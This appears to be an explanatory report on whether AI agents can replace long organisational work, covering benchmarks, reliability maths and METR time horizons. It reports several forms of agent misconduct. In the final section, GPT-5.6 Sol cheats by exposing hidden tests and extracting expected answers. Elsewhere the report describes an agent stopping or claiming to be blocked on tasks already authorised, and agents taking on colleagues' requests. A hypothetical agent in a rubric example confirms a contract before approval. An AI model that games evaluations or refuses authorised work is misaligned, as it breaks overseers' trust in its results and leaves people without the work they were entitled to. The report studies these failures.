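# AI agents and long, unglamorous organisational work: how far they can replace human labour

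## What long, ambiguous organisational work is, and what replacing it would mean

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools and reading the results. Agents can write software, build financial models and draft contracts. Organisations also depend on a lot of duller work, such as following up requests, reconciling records and reminding colleagues of what they promised. This work takes days or weeks, its requirements are rarely complete at the start, and people tend to notice it only when somebody stops doing it. Researchers have begun to test how much of it agents can take over, alone or in groups, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as taking over.

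### One working week

Suppose a manager at a company of eighty people messages the operations coordinator on Monday, "can you sort the Harlow renewal before Friday?" Harlow supplies the company's design software. The message doesn't specify what "sort" covers, how much the company is willing to pay or who decides. On Tuesday the coordinator finds that the purchasing system lists 140 licences while the IT department's register lists 122, and eventually works out that the other eighteen belong to people who have left. The renewal needs approval from the finance director, who is travelling and slow to answer. IT has also postponed a migration, which will delay the new starters' laptops, so the coordinator moves their induction and tells everyone involved. A dozen small requests interrupt this work. On Friday the coordinator writes a handover note for the colleague covering next week, opens the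 contract to check a detail, and finds a deadline that nobody had been asked to watch for. The contract renews automatically at 140 licences unless the company gives notice by midnight.

The week's work requires no technical skill beyond subtraction, but it is difficult because its parts depend on each other. The renewal takes about six hours spread over five days, and if Tuesday's licence count is wrong, the price in the approval request and the figure in the handover note will be wrong too. For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt eleven real professional projects so that an agent had to work from its own earlier files. They found, among other failures, a closing memo and a task register that gave different reasons for the project being held up.

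The manager's message is also an underspecified task, one whose full requirements the worker has to find out or infer. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) contains 130 healthcare and finance tasks written in this style. One request asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out today. It does not mention that someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors and recommended holding the reports, but left the $26 million figure in place.

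Interruptions matter because circumstances change while the work is under way. *ClawMark* (2026), a test of office work over several simulated days, changes mail, calendars and spreadsheets between days, sometimes without notice. It reports that six of seven models from early 2026 did worse on the second day of its three-day tasks, after the first outside change. Feedback can also come very late. The coordinator will learn whether 122 was the right number when Harlow's invoice arrives, perhaps two months later, when nobody remembers how the count was made.

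Organisational work also includes duties that nobody states. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to a simulated employee's mail, chat, calendar and files without assigning a task, and scored them on identifying what the employee needed to do and then doing it. The best of 17 models scored 0.70 out of 1. Across all runs, the agents raised 1,663 false alarms. In 60% of these they reopened a request that someone had already answered, and in 28% they took on a request addressed to a colleague.

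"Unglamorous" describes the status of such work and has little to do with its difficulty. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty remains even when the worker has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to obtain those things. In the paper's example, an HR employee must settle staff members' service dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the employee needs facts from a handbook, a merger agreement and the memories of a consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some of the information is confidential. The paper traces organisational difficulty to six conditions: how tasks depend on each other, who knows what, who may decide, when things must happen, whose interests diverge,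 and what changes along the way.

Workers may underrate this. In the survey behind *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), people thought that the tasks they found most pointless would need the least human involvement if AI took part. The survey measured what people believe, not how much human involvement the tasks actually need. Many people would call keeping a licence register pointless, but the register was half of what the coordinator needed on Tuesday.

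### What an agent is and how it works through a task

The language model in an agent only takes in text (or images) and produces text. Everything else comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and keeps it running. Many papers call this a harness. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

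For the Harlow renewal, the loop might start with the scaffold sending the model the manager's message and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as searching the mailbox for "Harlow". The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then uses them to choose its next action, such as opening the contract, exporting the register or comparing the names.

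Every result takes up room in the context window, the amount of text the model can work with at once, and models recall details less accurately as the window fills. When it is nearly full, the scaffold has the model summarise its progress and start again from the summary. The agent can also keep notes in a file outside the window and read them after the restart.

A summary preserves a conclusion more reliably than the doubts about it. For example, it may keep "Licence count checked, 122" but drop "the register was three weeks old". In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich reports seeing this in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents pursue open-ended goals together. After enough summaries, only the conclusion was left, and the agent treated it as settled.

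Keeping track of what has happened is another problem. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, distinguish an action the agent attempted, a call the software accepted, an effect that occurred in the target system, and an effect the agent has checked against the requirement. A mail server may accept an email requesting approval, for example, before the finance director has approved anything.

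A test of an agent measures the model and its scaffold together. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added restarts to the scaffold. Such fixes rely on assumptions about a model's weaknesses that no longer hold when a better model arrives. An agent may therefore fail a test because its model is weak or only because its scaffold is unsuitable.

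### Task, role and organisation

"Replacing" the coordinator could mean at least three things. An agent could do a task, such as combining the two licence lists into one. It could hold a role, which means taking requests from any source and staying answerable for them without constant supervision. Or a group of agents could run an organisation, filling its roles and also deciding what those roles are and who may approve what. In *MiniCorp* (2026), for example, agents run a simulated company week by week, and one of them, as chief executive, reviews the others' proposals.

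Success at tasks does not establish that an agent can hold a role, and one reason is that good pieces can make a bad whole. All seven systems that Liu and colleagues tested scored lower on the finished project than on its separate subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100. (The two scores use different criteria, so lost coherence may not explain the entire gap.)

A role also continues after any single task is delivered. Xu and colleagues contrast a long series of dependent steps, which ends when the agent submits its result, with a duty to keep a service within its limits for a quarter, which may need only a short run each week. The duty resembles a job, even though it can take much less work than the series of steps.

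A worker in a role must find the work as well as do it, and an agent can be good at the first but not the second. In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the outstanding tasks, the highest share of any model, but came seventh overall because it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it attempted. Stopping lowered its score because the simulated workplace had authorised every action in advance. A real finance director might well prefer to be asked, but an agent that stops on two in five tasks still needs someone to respond, and that person is doing part of the coordinator's job.

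Three well-known tests of professional work use self-contained tasks and give the agent one attempt from one fixed prompt. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even near-perfect scores on these tests would mean that people spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking, and would not show that whole jobs had gone. A job could shrink a great deal and still exist. Whether it would shrink enough for one person to do the work of five is a separate question, and a more important one for the workers who could lose their jobs.

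Running an organisation, whether with people or agents, adds problems that don't belong to any single role. Barres and colleagues observe that a group of capable agents still has to settle who holds the relevant knowledge, who can override whom and who signs off.

The levels need not be reached in order, though. The coordinator reconciles two registers because two departments each keep their own, and writes a handover note because people take holidays. A company designed around agents might need neither, in which case the work would disappear without any agent having become good at it. But Barres and colleagues expect agents to add coordination work too, because when agents produce drafts and code faster, everyone who depends on that output will have to adjust to everyone else more often.

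### How the same work can earn 65% or zero

Suppose researchers turn the Harlow renewal into a test. The agent must produce a reconciled licence list, a memo asking the finance director for approval, and a draft letter to Harlow. An expert writes a rubric, a list of requirements. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of work in banking, consulting and law, each requirement is a short statement that a grader can mark true or false. The grader may be a person, a program or an LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' output). Say the Harlow rubric has 20 requirements and the agent meets 13. One of the seven it misses is a prohibition, which it broke by telling Harlow that the renewal was confirmed before the finance director had approved it.

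The *rubric score* is the share of requirements met, here 13 out of 20, or 65%. Some tests give the requirements different weights:

$$\text{rubric score}=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,p_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is 1 if the work meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_c$ is the weight of that requirement. If the expert counts the prohibition five times as much as each other requirement, the same work scores 13 out of 24, or 54%.

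*All-or-nothing success* counts a task only if the agent meets every requirement and takes no forbidden action. The Harlow work scores zero, and would still score zero if it met 19 of the 20 requirements and failed only by breaking the prohibition or leaving a date out of the letter. A rubric score can be too generous. With equal weights, both of those near misses earn 95%, even though breaking the prohibition commits the company to a contract. In *ClawMark*, the best rubric score was 75.8 out of 100, and no system completed more than 20% of the tasks in full.

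Many tests set a pass mark somewhere in between, and the choice of mark can greatly change the reported pass rate. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, reports the same runs at three marks: 54% pass at 75%, 32% at 85%, and 7% at 95%. A lower mark allows more runs to pass despite trivial errors, but also despite disastrous ones. Finley and colleagues point out that an attempt at their fund-reporting task could pass at 95% even if it made the wrong decision about releasing the reports.

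The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which evaluators, working without a checklist, judge the agent's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* uses it as the headline figure for the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. On the Harlow renewal, evaluators would presumably prefer the coordinator's version, so the project would not raise the agent's rate. But an agent can sometimes score better on this comparison than on a rubric, because professionals miss things too.

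A *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which an agent is estimated to succeed half the time. The Harlow renewal would count in that estimate as one failure on a six-hour task, alongside results from many shorter and longer tasks. Waiting time is excluded, so if chasing the finance director took ten minutes of work and four days of waiting, only the ten minutes would count towards the task's length, even though the agent could lose track of the task during the wait.

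### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theory can explain why errors build up over long work and what would stop them, but it cannot supply the error rates of actual agents. Benchmarks measure performance on work that testers were able to package and grade. Barres and colleagues used a language model to classify benchmark papers and found that only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks were described as including any of the study's six organisational conditions. Simulated workplaces and businesses can show whether an agent keeps up its duties as colleagues and records change, though *WorkWorlds* (2026) notes that two earlier simulations set up a fresh environment for every task and so lack the accumulated history of a real company. Experiments that vary the organisational rules for groups of agents can show which rules make a difference. Case reports like Kozobarich's establish that something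 can happen but give little indication of how often. Evidence on whether employers actually need fewer people has to come from company records, field trials and labour statistics, which arrive slowly and mix the effect of AI with other changes in the economy. Surveys are quicker, but they record perceptions. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) states that its estimates capture what managers think AI does to hiring, which may differ from its actual effect.

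## The theory of why long and ambiguous work is hard for agents

The simplest theory of long work treats a task as a chain of steps, all of which have to go right. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and the outcome of one step has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through $n$ steps is

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = p^n$$

In OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate a computer, the figure for $n$ is 318 steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a task of that length about 4% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will finish about 73% of the time. A manager who watched either agent for a few minutes would probably see only competent work.

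The same arithmetic can make progress look sudden. On a 318-step task, cutting the error rate per step from 10% to 1% raises the chance of finishing from almost zero to 4%, which is still too low to matter to an employer. Cutting the error rate again, to 0.1%, raises that chance to about 73%.

### From steps to hours

Steps are a poor unit for comparing tasks, since one agent may update a register in a single step and another may take six. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in human working time instead. Ord's model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of work, if nothing has failed so far, stays the same from start to finish. Success then halves with every additional $T_{50}$, the agent's 50% time horizon:

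$$\Pr(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

If every step represents the same amount of human time, this is equivalent to the chain of steps, with length measured in time instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

An agent with a $T_{50}$ of 16 hours would complete the six-hour Harlow renewal 77% of the time and a 40-hour task about 18% of the time. An employer who wanted 80% success could hand over tasks of up to about five hours. For 99% success, the limit drops to about 14 minutes.

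Ord proposed the constant-hazard model because it fitted measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. The fit wasn't perfect. A constant hazard implies that an AI model's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be between a sixth and a quarter.

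### Repairs, shared causes and steps that don't matter

The chain model makes three assumptions that are plainly false for office work, and correcting each of them raises the predicted success rate.

Agents notice and repair some of their errors. If an agent with a 1% error rate catches half its errors before they do damage, its chance of finishing 318 steps rises from 4% to 20%. If it catches nine in ten, the chance is 73%, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. In 2025, METR's staff read transcripts of failed runs and saw later models adapting to their mistakes, whereas an early GPT-4 model had repeated the action that failed. But an agent can repair an error only if it sees evidence of it in time, and Harlow's invoice would come too late.

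Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the average error rate is still 1% per step, but it is 0.1% in the half of tasks that suit the agent and 1.9% in the other half. The agent then finishes 36% of its 318-step tasks, because most of the errors fall in tasks that it would have failed anyway. But a second attempt, or a second agent built on the same model, will tend to fail on the same tasks, so it provides less of a check than its average success rate suggests.

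Some steps also don't affect the outcome. If only half of the 318 steps can spoil the result, the agent needs to get just those 159 right, and its chance of success is again about 20%. All-or-nothing scoring increases the number of steps that matter, and a lenient rubric reduces it.

The per-step error rate may also rise during a task, for example as the context window fills up or as earlier errors mislead the agent, which would make long tasks harder than the model predicts. Whether the rate rises or falls has been surprisingly hard to measure.

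In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{a}}$$

With $a = 1$, this is the constant-hazard model. With $a$ below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $a$ were below 1 for every AI model and mostly close to 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37, so they would do better than agents on very long tasks even if both had the same 50% horizon. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, changing the curve greatly changes the predicted success rates on tasks much shorter or much longer than 16 hours.

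| With a 50% horizon of 16 hours | Constant hazard ($a=1$) | Declining hazard ($a=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| Longest task at 80% success | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 18% | 30% |

The 99% row matters most for routine work but is the least certain. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long.

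Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the lower exponent can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and half have one of 64 hours, with a constant hazard in each, average success is 45% on 16-hour tasks and 36% on 32-hour tasks. A single constant hazard shared by all tasks would predict only 20% on the 32-hour tasks, the square of 45%. The risk therefore appears to fall with length, although it is constant within every task. Ord raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote, and suggested that it might be one reason human success declines more slowly, since METR's human data mixed people of different ability.

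Comparing repeated attempts at a task with a single attempt at a longer one can show whether an agent's hazard, its risk of failing at each moment, is constant or changes with the length of the task. If the hazard is constant, two successes at an eight-hour task are as likely as one success at a sixteen-hour task of the same kind. If the two successes are likelier, the hazard must rise with length. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the test pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models, including o3 and GPT-5 from 2025. In the newer release, it did so for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao included all tasks, but for none when the analysis kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

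Even a rising hazard could mean either that errors compound during the work or that tasks which take people longer are disproportionately harder for agents. The difference matters to an employer because dividing a week's work into fresh daily sessions would help with compounding errors but do little about hard tasks. Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths to find out which explanation is right.

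### Doing the same thing every week

Colleagues can rely on recurring work, such as reconciling the licence register every month or checking the payroll every week, only if it comes out right each time. A suitable measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $s$, then pass^k equals $s^k$, the same formula as for a chain of $k$ steps. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a 59% chance of getting through 52 weekly payroll checks without an error, and one that is right 95% of the time has a 7% chance.

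In other kinds of work, occasional success is enough. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs only one success in a thousand attempts and can discard the rest. The same model could therefore be excellent at finding proofs but too unreliable to run a payroll.

An average success rate doesn't determine pass^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at every task has the same average as one that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth. But pass^5, the share of tasks an agent completes on all five attempts, is 59% for the first agent and 90% for the second. The second is also much easier to employ, because its manager can find out which task not to give it.

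To estimate pass^k, testers run a task more than $k$ times and ask what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contains only successes. With $y$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{y}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Eight successes in ten runs give 56 all-successful groups of three out of 120, so pass^3 is about 47%.

Real agents have fixed blind spots to some extent. Zhao cites a count of repeated runs in METR's data in which 83% of the sets either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites an estimate that requiring an agent to succeed four times out of four makes its 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. With a constant hazard and every task equally risky, it would be four times shorter. The estimated reduction leaves the agent with a 16-hour horizon at about seven hours.

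### When the requirement is missing

All of this takes for granted that the agent knows what it is supposed to achieve. Suppose instead that the request omits one requirement, and that the agent finds it out with probability $q$. The chance of success is then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = q\,p^n$$

and no improvement in $p$ can lift it above $q$. An agent that reconciles Harlow's licence lists flawlessly still fails the company if it never learns of the renewal deadline. Several such gaps multiply in the same way as steps. With three, each of which the agent closes 80% of the time, even perfect execution succeeds only 51% of the time.

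Reading more helps an agent if somebody has written the answer down, but often nobody has. A 2025 article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked why people still wrote their own emails when models could already draft them well. It examined emails its author had received and found that a model would have lacked the context to answer them. The model wouldn't have known whether the author wanted the job on offer, when the author was free, or what two people had agreed in an earlier conversation. Access to a calendar solves part of this. In-person conversations leave nothing to search unless the company starts recording them, which would raise objections. In METR's tests from the same period, agents similarly struggled in environments that gave no clear feedback or required them to seek out information.

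An agent can also ask a question, which is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the time that guess would waste, exceeds the time the question takes. If a question takes ten minutes of the manager's time and a wrong guess wastes four hours, the agent should ask whenever it is more than about 4% likely to be wrong. But the agent can only apply this rule if it knows that something is missing, and it won't know this for the worst omissions, such as the Harlow deadline, which nobody would have thought to ask about.

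Cutting the work into small pieces doesn't remove the problem and can make it worse. Whoever divides the work has to know how the pieces depend on each other, and much of an organisation's context is knowledge of that kind. If these dependencies are ignored, one could argue naively, as Epoch AI's article points out, that agents able to do every one-second task could run the whole economy, since any job divides into seconds.

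### Learning on the job

People close most of these gaps by staying in a job. A new coordinator has to ask only once who approves software purchases, and by the third month also knows that the finance director doesn't answer email on Thursdays. But a model's parameters don't change as it works, so it keeps only what is in its context window or its notes.

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), made an influential argument that large companies were holding back from language models because the models lacked basic abilities needed for normal, humanlike labour, mainly learning on the job, and not because managers were stodgy. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for the podcast's production work. In a December essay on the podcast's site, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used the same point to criticise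 AI companies that were training models on one piece of office software after another. Patel argued that this training was pointless if models would soon learn by themselves at work, and that if they wouldn't, general human-level AI was not close. Patel guessed that learning at a human level might take another five to ten years.

One standard reply is that a longer context window would let a model hold months of experience. The other is that an agent can write down what it learns, as people do, and read its notes later.

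Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests the second reply directly. An agent plays ten times through the opening of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-driven board game. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. The scaffold compresses the agent's context several times in each playthrough, so the agent can reliably keep specific lessons only by writing notes.

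At first the results favoured Patel. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played no better after 30 attempts than at the start. The agents tried few of the available decks, and they went on losing cards to an avoidable penalty. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round, against 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggests that bad notes were only part of the trouble. (A later guide with more explicit instructions helped more.)

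That changed after about three months. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives after ten playthroughs than in separate runs with only two, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Scores have also risen. Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under similar conditions, and the best models now have a higher average score than the median participant and occasionally match the best one. Some of the rise came from GPT-6 Astra, which earned a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card that Epoch AI has since banned.

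Longer context has helped less. When Epoch AI compared two settings in August, four of five models scored better when the scaffold compressed their context at 250,000 tokens (word fragments) than when it waited until the window was nearly full. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points lower with the longer context. Only Claude Fable 5 scored higher with it, by 11.9 points. Scaffolds may not have the same advantage over plain context on other tasks. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained exactly as much from earlier tasks when it simply learned from its context as when it ran inside Claude Code, a full scaffold.

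EBR-bench has made it hard to maintain the strong form of Patel's argument, that notes can't substitute for learning. But it is a game with fixed rules and a score, while in an office approval limits change and old notes become wrong. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents got worse at tasks they had already solved just because the scaffold had gained new tools, skills or helper agents, and their accumulated memory helped only inconsistently.

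Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that missing learning abilities make models less productive, and that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems could not edit the podcast's videos. These views are compatible because AI research, like mathematics, offers many goals that a computer can measure, so models that are poor at ordinary jobs could still speed up the research that produces models that learn better.

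Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this loop will run for long on a fixed supply of computing power and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and puts the median date for full automation at 2040. The two forecasts are a decade apart because they differ on how far AI research can accelerate itself, and evidence about office work can do little to settle that.

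### When delegation pays

An agent can be worth using long before it is reliable, provided that somebody checks its work. Suppose a task takes a person $H$ hours. Delegating it costs $B$ hours to write the brief and $R$ hours to review the result, whatever happens. The agent succeeds with probability $s$. If it fails, the reviewer notices with probability $d$ and does the task again from scratch, which takes $H$ hours. If the reviewer misses the error, it costs the organisation the equivalent of $L$ hours. Delegation saves time if

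$$B + R + (1-s)\big(dH + (1-d)L\big) < H$$

For a task that takes a person a working day, with $H = 8$, $B = 0.5$, $R = 1.5$, $d = 0.8$ and $L = 40$, briefing and review leave six hours to save. An average failure adds 14.4 hours, so delegation saves time on average only if the agent fails less than 6/14.4 of the time, which means $s$ must exceed about 58%. Under a constant hazard, the agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 71% of eight-hour tasks, which is above this threshold. Delegating the task to it takes an expected 6.2 hours, less than two hours below the original eight.

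The threshold is sensitive to how much time each undetected error loses and how many errors the reviewer catches. If an undetected error loses the organisation 400 hours, which is plausible for a wrong payment or a breach of contract, $s$ must exceed 93%. If the loss stays at 40 hours but the reviewer catches only half the errors, $s$ must exceed 75%. Missing requirements are dangerous because a reviewer who doesn't know about the Harlow deadline can't notice that it's missing, so $d$ for that error is close to zero.

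The inequality leaves out the price of running the agent, which would raise the threshold. It also leaves out human errors, which would lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot on tedious work.

For small tasks, the obstacle is instead the time spent on briefing and review. If these together take as long as the task, delegation saves no time even when the agent always succeeds. Much organisational work consists of such tasks, including ten-minute reminders and half-hour reconciliations. If a reconciliation takes 30 minutes, explaining it takes 24 and checking it takes 9, delegating it once loses time even with a perfect agent. But if the agent keeps the explanation and uses it for twenty reconciliations, briefing takes about a minute for each. If each undetected error loses two hours and the detection rate is the same 80%, delegation then saves time once the success rate exceeds about 59%.

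## Tests graded by how long the task takes a person

A manager deciding whether to delegate work to an agent needs to know how often agents succeed at tasks of that length. The most widely cited figures come from METR, which measures an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. METR estimates that the best model of early 2026 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, a later model from the same developer completed only a fifth of the tasks, which typically take a person about an hour and a half.

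### How METR turns test results into hours

METR begins with tasks that a program can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The examples in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* include picking the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds, and converting data between two formats by working out the rules from examples, which takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, which takes eight hours, is making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

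Next, skilled people make timed attempts at the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and usually get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of the task. If a task has no successful timed attempt, METR's staff estimate its length.

The agent then attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail, with a threshold based on human performance where the score is continuous. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

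$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. On METR's curve the odds equal $(h/t)^\beta$, where $t$ is the task's length and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the length at which the odds are even. Here the odds fall sixteenfold as the length rises sixteenfold, so $\beta = 1$ and each doubling of length halves the odds. The 50% horizon is therefore four hours, and the 80% horizon is one hour. Real results never lie exactly on a curve,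 so METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

### From two seconds to half a day

METR published its original study in March 2025 and later added OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite and 165 on the old one. For models since 2024, it was 89 days on the new suite.

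Some of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The new suite steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

Growth in early 2026 was fast even by these standards. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the earlier forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because the interval around it was so wide.

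| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite.

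### Why the measure is running out

None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths are staff estimates. METR compared such estimates with measured times and concluded that about 80% are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task rated at 16 hours could plausibly take anywhere from four to 64 hours. The highest estimates are also more likely to be too high than too low, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

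Once an agent passes most of the suite, its 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and the result starts to depend on the shape of the curve. A better agent can then get a shorter 50% horizon. Suppose one agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 67% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and if they keep halving whenever the length quadruples, they will be even at 16 hours. A second agent passes 89% of the one-hour tasks and the same 67% of the four-hour tasks. Its odds fall faster, from 8:1 to 2:1, and at that rate they will be even at eight hours. Its 50% horizon is therefore half the first agent's, although its 80% horizon is twice as long, at two hours instead of one.

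METR found the same effect in real data. When it changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the 50% horizon to just over seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Correcting for noise in the task lengths would lower the estimate by perhaps 25–40%, though the size of this correction is very uncertain.

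METR's task lengths ignore people who tried and failed, and in the original study nearly half of the attempts at tasks longer than a minute failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's horizon. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the trend.

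The horizon can double at a steady rate while the difficulty of the tasks models can do rises unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

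### When the agent cheats

The most serious difficulty came in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

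METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them also leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

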